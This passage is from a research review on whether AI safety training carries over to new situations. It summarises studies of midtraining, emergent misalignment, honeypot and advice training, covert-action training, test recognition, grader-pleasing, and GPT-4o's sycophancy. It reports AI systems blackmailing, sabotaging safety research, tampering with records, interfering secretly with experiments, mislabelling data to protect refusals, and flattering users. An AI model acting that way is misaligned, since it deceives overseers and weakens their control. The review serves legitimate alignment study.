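| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The "fine-tuning only" column shows results for a version of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its specification before answering. Midtraining helped the older Qwen2.5 far more than Qwen3, for which fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the harmful actions. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, both methods brought Qwen3's rate of harmful actions close to zero, which closed the gap between them. At that point the test can't show which method is better, so midtraining's advantage on harder problems is unknown.

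These are also fairly small open models. One of the researchers explained in a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the agentic experiments applied midtraining to models already trained as assistants, although the method is meant for base models.

### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Developers disagree about whether a specification should mostly list rules or mostly explain values. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated the rules without explanation, one added the reasons for each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were the same length, and all three had the same amount of training data.

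Adding subrules or reasons reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. The two additions differed more in their effect on policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% with bare rules to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons.

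Unlike a subrule, a reason can help with cases that nobody foresaw, as the rule's purpose did with Fuller's truck in the park. But a later paper, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found little benefit from reasons. It trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that also shared five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a rule to favour America.

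They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. In 92% of the harmful answers from the constitution-trained models, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The results were similar whichever constitution the model had learned.

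The two results conflict less than they appear to. The first study gave reasons why an AI model shouldn't protect itself at others' expense, and its tests examined that behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues used national advantage as a reason for not helping someone make a weapon, which is a strange reason and gives little guidance about where the rule stops. They also applied direct pressure to break the rules, and trained only one model per constitution. So the benefit of giving reasons may depend on whether they are good reasons for the rule, and even then it may not last through training that rewards breaking the rule.

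### How easily contrary examples change the result

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They point out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American even if it never saw the cheese transcripts. To find out whether the documents changed what the model learned from the transcripts, they calculated

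(effect of the documents with cheese training) − (effect of the documents without it)

Suppose the documents raise pro-American answers from 30% to 50% in models without cheese training, and from 32% to 52% in models with it. Both increases are 20 points, so the difference between them is zero, and the documents have influenced the model's opinions but not its interpretation of the cheese data. Testing six models on two values gave twelve estimates of this difference. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. Although Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and ran each condition once, the cheese result seems to depend a good deal on the model.

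The agentic results replicated better. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, midtraining and fine-tuning together gave rates of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the published figures. Fine-tuning alone gave 48% and 14%, so adding midtraining lowered Qwen3's rate by only about three points.

They also built a larger experiment in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that sets out how to share work among crews regardless of cost. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about the charter and another on documents about choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer. On new cases where the approaches conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time,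 and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the assignments, 164 examples, with ones that supported the other approach. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. They regard this as a weakness of midtraining, and it is one for a developer, but it is also a reasonable inference from the data. In the first model's examples, "choose the cheapest crew" now fitted every case, while "follow the charter" fitted only 98%. The CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin from the same proportion of informative levels.

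Real preference data contain far more than 2% errors. Random errors shouldn't have this effect, but consistent ones might, for example if raters reward flattery in the few comparisons where flattery and accuracy conflict.

After fine-tuning with the 164 contrary examples, the model that had read about the charter became much more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as following it became more expensive. It still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it which rule it followed wouldn't have revealed the change.

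Documents describing a rule also had only a partial effect when no fine-tuning example demonstrated that rule. When every fine-tuning example followed the charter but two of its seven clauses never affected the answer, GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses 53% of the time in new cases. A model that hadn't read the charter did so 19% of the time. In another experiment, models read about an invented programming language and then practised four of its rules. As they practised, they used four other rules, which they had only read about, less often. The largest model's use of those rules fell from 75% to 50%.

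OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The two copies answered questions close to the documents differently, but the differences tended to disappear after reasoning training, and neither copy did consistently better on more realistic chat and agentic tests. This is a weaker test of the cheese hypothesis than it seems, because the later training included no safety examples whose interpretation the documents could have influenced.

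Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a more encouraging result from combining synthetic document fine-tuning with chat fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Flash kept the traits in unfamiliar conditions after both kinds of training, but the researchers credit the chat fine-tuning with making the traits robust.

### When a narrow bad habit spreads

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the rival rules in advance, but emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, was a surprise. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned language models on coding requests answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.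 It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational.

The educational version is informative because it changed what the code implied about the assistant while keeping the code insecure. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "act against the user's interests" both fit the original examples, but only the first fits the educational ones, where the user asks for deliberately bad code.

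Broad misalignment usually appears in a minority of answers. Researchers often ask the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and have another model rate the answers for misalignment and coherence. Puri and Prakash (*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 2026) fine-tuned two open models on harmful medical or financial advice and got misaligned answers to these questions between 1.2% and 8% of the time. They describe this as comparable to the original result with insecure code.

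Training examples don't have to be bad to produce bad behaviour. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told Qureshi (2026) about an experiment with 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. Each fact fits many people, so a filter that checks one example at a time would pass all 90, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. After training on them, a GPT model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed Hitler's political views, although the data contained no politics.

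### Explanations for the spread

Evans's leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character that the model plays. Hardly any characters in the pretraining text are malicious when writing Python but admirable in everything else. Generally malicious characters are more common, so playing one is an easier way to fit the fine-tuning data. When OpenAI replicated the work, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

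According to Puri and Prakash's summary, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if a KL penalty discourages changes to its behaviour elsewhere. But the general solution fits the training data better than a narrow solution with weight changes of the same overall size, and it is more robust to disturbance. This is an inductive bias towards the broader rule, like the CoinRun agent's bias towards "go right".

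Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they report the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

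They also found that changing the format of the data, by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The internal changes from training also differed between datasets. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent misalignment in general. When Li, Dai and colleagues took this direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

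These results count against a complete and uniform change of character, but they are compatible with a character that appears more readily in some contexts than others. Evans's own experiments support this second possibility. In one, his team trained a model on recipes that contained something poisonous if they included seafood and were otherwise normal. The model then behaved normally on most subjects but badly whenever the sea came up. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. The normal recipes had ruled out the rule "always do harm", and the model learned a narrower rule that was still much broader than "add poison to seafood recipes".

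Some of the reported effects may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment while repeatedly training models towards bad behaviour and back, and found that the size of the effect depended heavily on these features. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data could quickly restore a misaligned model, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

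Evans's seafood result is also relevant to inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy that gives the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour during training, as the educational version of the insecure code did. His team tested inoculation prompting, diluting the bad data, and retraining on good data. All three made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training context, and a developer who doesn't know that context may never test such prompts.

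### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Evans expects that narrow training in ethical behaviour would also generalise beyond its domain. The best evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic conversations across several domains. The improvements extended to a set of more than 50 alignment, safety and benefit evaluations outside the training distribution. The model was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with prompts. Another comparison used two models whose training differed in only 5% of the compute, which for one model went to training that rewarded beneficial behaviour in health conversations. The paper concludes that such training can produce broad improvements.

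Good behaviour may still generalise less readily than bad. If models learn by inferring what sort of assistant would give the answers in the data, a deliberately poisonous recipe is strong evidence of malice, because a well-meaning assistant would almost never write one. But either kind of assistant might write a wholesome recipe, so it is only weak evidence of good character. Good examples should be stronger evidence when behaving well is difficult or requires a sacrifice, as in the agentic tests.

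Evans points out that developers want one particular kind of alignment, which Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes at great length, whereas almost any kind of misalignment is bad. Developers also need that alignment to be far more reliable than an improvement in average scores on 50 evaluations can establish.

### What carries over to preference data

Most of this evidence, including the cheese transcripts, the insecure code and the seafood recipes, comes from demonstrations, which show a model what to do but not what to avoid. Comparisons also include a rejected response, but this helps distinguish between the possible rules only if they rank some of the pairs differently.

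Puri and Prakash tested this directly with 1,000 pairs of responses to medical questions, and separately with 1,000 pairs about finance. In each pair, one response gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, and they labelled the harmful one as preferred. They used the same pairs to train reward models and ordinary language models, then tested them on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects. These are the results for models built on Llama:

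| What they trained | Favoured harmful advice before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0% | 88% | 98% |
| Language model, on the preferred responses only | 25% | 54% | 56% |
| Language model, with DPO on the pairs | 25% | 67% | 71% |

A language model "favoured" the harmful response if it gave that response a higher average probability per token. The reward model's preference reversed even on the seven subjects outside its training data, where it favoured harmful advice in 86% of pairs after medical training and 97% after financial training. The medical labels, for example, fitted both "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice", and the reward model learned something close to the second.

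The learned rule did not always extend to the eight open-ended questions, where the reward model favoured the harmful answer in only 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points, so a developer who looked at that score alone could easily miss the problem. When Puri and Prakash trained a reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, it still came to favour harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. They suggest this happened because the polite answers, like the harmful ones, tended to be vaguer and more reassuring.

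The reversal of preferences did not carry over directly to what the language models wrote. The models trained with DPO gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at the open-ended questions, although the Llama version gave a higher probability to the harmful response in most test pairs. Training on the preferred responses alone changed the ranking less but produced some misaligned answers. Testing how a model ranks responses can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing what it writes, even after the same training.

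Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against their reversed reward models, but the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives some idea of the risk. After medical training, harmful answers scored 2.6 points higher on average than sound ones. If a policy started with one harmful answer for every 1,000 sound ones, optimisation with the penalty's weight, β, at 1 would raise this to about 14 per 1,000. With β at 0.1, the policy would almost always give the harmful answer.

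Other studies show that reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment without a reversed reward model. Puri and Prakash cite experiments by Magnus Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in which training on a language model's grades produced more misalignment than training on the same number of demonstrations, even when the grading criteria looked harmless. Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on tasks when Anthropic trained it in realistic coding environments. When researchers later used it to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

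There is much less evidence that midtraining can influence which rule a model learns when reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model with their ship assignments. With demonstrations, midtraining on text about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34% over a control model. With reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments, the increase was only 8%. A version that reasoned before answering often quoted the charter, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

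## Experiments on whether safety training carries over to new situations

The experiments on ambiguous examples compared rules that researchers had picked in advance. A developer who trains a model to be safe usually can't list the different rules it might learn, so most tests of safety training are simpler. Researchers train the model in some situations, then count how often it behaves badly in others.

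### Preferences and demonstrations in chat

An early result favoured preference-based training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning on demonstrations, reinforcement learning against a reward model, and best-of-16 sampling, using models with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each output beat a reference answer. In one experiment, models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news articles. In another, models trained on ordinary instructions were tested on two new sets of instructions. Those in the harder set had several steps that built on one another.

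Reinforcement learning beat demonstrations on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a better model can still lose just as much performance in moving from one to the other. For example, if one model falls from 60% to 40% and another from 50% to 30%, both lose 20 points. Kirk and colleagues call this loss the generalisation gap. It was about the same for all three methods on the news articles and the easier new instructions, and reinforcement learning had a clearly smaller gap only on the multi-step instructions.

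The reward model's accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries. People agree less with each other about the news summaries, so the drop may not mean the reward model got worse at judging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 candidate summaries, did worse on news because the model writing the candidates did worse.

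Reinforcement learning also made the summaries less diverse. When the model summarised the same post repeatedly, its summaries were much more alike than those of the model trained on demonstrations. A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and diversity.

These experiments tested text quality, and later work on agent safety doesn't support such a simple ranking of methods. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to use tools safely. Training on demonstrations alone led to better safety scores and fewer needless refusals than reinforcement learning alone, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's usefulness on two benchmarks. Using both worked best. The reinforcement learning relied on feedback from a safety model, so this wasn't a direct test of human preference data.

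### Why chat training left a gap

Anthropic found a more serious problem in its agentic misalignment tests, where Claude Opus 4, acting as an agent, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*: Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these.

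Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in helpfulness and harmlessness used conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chat. But an agent that can send emails can do harm in ways that never came up in the responses raters compared, as with the earlier example of the agent trained in a sandbox without real email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story might.

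In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. Its safety training therefore seems to have become partly tied to the Claude character.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that misalignment fell during further reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. The evidence against the second is weaker, because they ran that training only on environments that targeted harmlessness and so couldn't have detected damage from training on other tasks, such as coding.

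There is independent evidence of the gap, though. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, but all four still behaved unsafely as agents.

### Training on the test and training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by training on scenarios like the tests. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of "honeypots", in which an AI has a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. They then sampled responses and used a language model to remove those in which the AI acted unethically. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

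| Additional training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor. Training used about 10,000 transcripts, all showing an AI doing the right thing in a situation very like the test, yet about two thirds of the bad behaviour remained.

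To get responses with ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions when sampling the responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The reasoning was in the visible response, since they had turned off the model's separate internal reasoning. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. With these instructions, the model spent more of its response working through its obligations, whereas it might otherwise typically mention in a sentence or two that it wouldn't sabotage a rival system.

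Selecting responses with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary preference-based training worked even worse than the 15% result, apparently because the reward model was also bad at scoring behaviour in these scenarios. It had much the same gap as the policy, so optimising against it further would probably not have solved the problem.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the approval process. Claude takes the problem seriously but declines to choose a threshold. It suggests letting the defences act immediately only when their measures are easy to reverse, and having people make any decision that could cut off customers.

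Advice about a power grid looks much less like the test than another honeypot does, but training on it worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The subject matter alone doesn't explain this. Claude drafted and revised each question, wrote an answer under instructions to follow its constitution, and then rewrote that answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Misalignment was 2% when the researchers skipped revising the questions, which is within the margin of error, but 19% when they skipped rewriting the answers, barely better than with no additional training.

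### Why one improvement spread and the other didn't

Training on honeypots reduced blackmail and sabotage but did not improve the model's results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of bad behaviour. Of the models compared, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

The likely reason is that honeypot data fit a narrow rule as well as a broad one. A model could learn to act with integrity, or it could learn only to avoid blackmail when it finds compromising emails and a threat of replacement, and either rule would produce good results on the honeypot tests. The advice data also fit a narrow rule, which is to give users ethical advice. But that rule would not stop a model from blackmailing an engineer, because nobody in that scenario asks for advice. If advice training reduces blackmail, the model must have learned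 something broader.

This makes the 1% from advice better evidence of generalisation than the 1% from honeypots. It is also a good reason not to train on a test, since the developer loses a way to detect the problem and may not have fixed it.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypot data. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on honeypot data. This is consistent with honeypot training carrying over poorly to new situations, but it doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in other ways.

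The advice data were not fully independent of the test, because Claude generated them from a description of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Advice written to address one known failure may do less to prevent failures that nobody has anticipated. The broader assessment gives some reassurance, but Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of it for the comparison.

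### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model had learned from pretraining. They trained a base model on synthetic documents and then gave it ordinary chat training, a method similar to model spec midtraining. The documents included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

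Many of the stories described ordinary events, such as a difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or coping with criticism, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

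Models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. Models that remembered its contents better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise the text. But the models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still has this inconsistency, so training on the documents hasn't made the model fully adopt the character they describe.

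### Unused tools and later training

The researchers also changed the reinforcement learning environments, most of which contained little besides a user's harmful request. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions but left the request unchanged. The tools were no help with the request, and a human was always present, yet results on the honeypot tests improved faster. The effect was small, and it can't be attributed to the tools alone because the instructions changed too. Perhaps a model that has only refused harmful requests in plain chat learns to treat the presence of tools as a sign that different rules apply.

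Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits of documents and demonstrations survive reinforcement learning, using four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on constitutional documents, and two of those had trained on better demonstrations as well. All four then went through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout.

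That shows that harmlessness training doesn't make the earlier stages redundant. It doesn't show that they would survive training that rewards something else, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Other experiments on this point disagree:

- *Safety Training May Persist* used DPO to make agents safer and then used it again to make them more helpful. About 84% of the safety gain remained. If the first stage had raised a safety score by 50 points, the second would have taken back eight.
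- *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to search for information. Their search queries became less safe, although a penalty on movement towards harmful internal states restored the original level within 200 training steps.

Neither kind of training was meant to make the model unsafe. The difference may come from the method, the tasks or how thorough the original safety training was.

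### Comparing preferences, demonstrations and documents

The figures don't show which kind of training contributes most, because the experiments differed in several ways. The fall from 22% to 1% came from training a finished assistant on demonstrations and is an average over three tests. The fall from 65% to 19% came from training a base model on documents and was measured only on blackmail. The datasets also differed in size by a factor of about 100.

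Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a scaled-down run of Claude 4's preference-based safety training. The rate of agentic misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off early. The DPO experiment also used preferences but trained on agentic tasks, and it produced a large improvement. The weakness in Claude 4's preference data was therefore probably poor coverage of agentic tasks rather than the use of comparisons.

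Anthropic found that training on documents, training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning work best together. Documents can describe a character and its reasons at length before the model has practised any behaviour. Demonstrations show how those reasons apply to a particular case, and reinforcement learning corrects the model's behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

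### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to teach models a general rule against covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short specification before acting. The specification forbids covert actions, requires the model to report violations, and allows no exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

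They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built for different uses so that they wouldn't resemble the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models also quoted the specification when reasoning in new environments. This is strong evidence that the training affected behaviour beyond the trained scenarios, though some rare, serious failures remained.

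The improvement was much smaller on conversations chosen to represent real use of ChatGPT, where deception typically means falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. The deception rate in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. Still, the result suggests that a thirtyfold improvement in artificial scenarios may not carry over to ordinary use.

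### When the model recognises the test

One possible reason for the difference is that models can often tell when they are being tested. After the training, o3 and o4-mini showed more awareness of this in their reasoning. When the researchers edited that reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed remarks about being tested and rarer if they added them.

A made-up example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort a result. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If the only effect of training is that the model now recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. OpenAI thinks this effect explains some of the reduction it measured, but nobody knows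 how much.

Training for general abilities can also make a model more likely to say it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 said this rose from 2% to 20.6% during such training, before any safety training. Later changes varied by scenario. In one about falsifying logs, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest about logs or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight or rewards.

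Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model's good behaviour from attempts to please its grader. They trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what an automated grader rewards. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

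| Version of o3, before safety training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version would look honest in any test where it believed the grader wanted honesty. This doesn't establish how the released o3 behaves, since safety training came later. But it shows a limit to the remedy that worked in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels. If a grader correctly rewards good behaviour in every training example, "behave well" and "do what the grader rewards" always earn the same score, so adding more varied examples won't distinguish them.

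Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed a deliberately extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model two personas and gave it the same questions labelled either A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on A alone, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. Training had selected the Alice persona, which refuses B questions, without making the model forget the answers. Such a neat split would be surprising in an ordinary model, but a model that distinguishes tests from real use could in principle improve on one and get worse on the other.

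Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs in September 2026, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, both because of these statements and because it had three days for testing.

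### What a rate of zero supports

Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to May 2026 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in new situations. The later models' scores are better evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that they don't guarantee safety outside the tests.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran versions of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times, using four models from three companies, and observed no harmful actions. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of harmful actions of up to about 6%. More runs would lower that limit, but only for the same scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* argues that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers' training now covers them, and that a real test needs harder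 and less familiar ones.

Models that avoid one kind of bad behaviour can still show another. None of the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on constitutions blackmailed anyone. But after reinforcement learning on those constitutions, between 15% and 40.5% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were subtly misaligned, compared with 1% for the original model. Some of these answers counted as misaligned because they were politically sensitive.

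Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures. In one fictional scenario, an AI lab plans to remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the agent running the experiment has already objected. In another, a company founder asks the agent to help hide a suspicious payment. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment without permission | Tampered with financial records |
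|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The Claude models always told the team when they had interfered, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these results don't estimate how often such things happen in real use. But they show that a model with a perfect score on blackmail can still fail in other conflicts with the people it works for. Even Sonnet 4.6's zero is compatible with a true rate of about 14% in that scenario.

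Another of their experiments suggests that safety training can also carry over too far. They asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In each transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, it did so only 3.3% of the time.

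Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to care about, involving AI welfare and mass surveillance. The concern behind those refusals generalised to the unfamiliar task of labelling data, where it overrode the honesty that Claude's constitution also requires. A stricter definition of compliance largely fixed the problem for Opus 4.8, which then labelled 92.2% of cases correctly. Under the original definition, adding an option to decline helped less. The model mostly declined, but it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

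## What deployed assistants show

Users put released assistants in situations that researchers did not think to test, so deployment gives evidence about distribution shifts that safety tests miss. The failure most clearly linked to human preferences is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea users proposed and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

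The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough reason to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published specification), and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how memory was used and how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour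 agreeable answers.

The thumbs signal came from ChatGPT users, who, unlike InstructGPT's contractors, had no instructions and were judging answers to their own questions. Lambert worried that paid raters might not share users' preferences, but here OpenAI gave more weight to users' own ratings, and the model got worse by OpenAI's own standards.

Before the release, the model did well on established automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

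The model had learned a different rule from the one OpenAI had written down. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had an entire section against sycophancy.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, so the prompts had changed as well as the people judging the responses.

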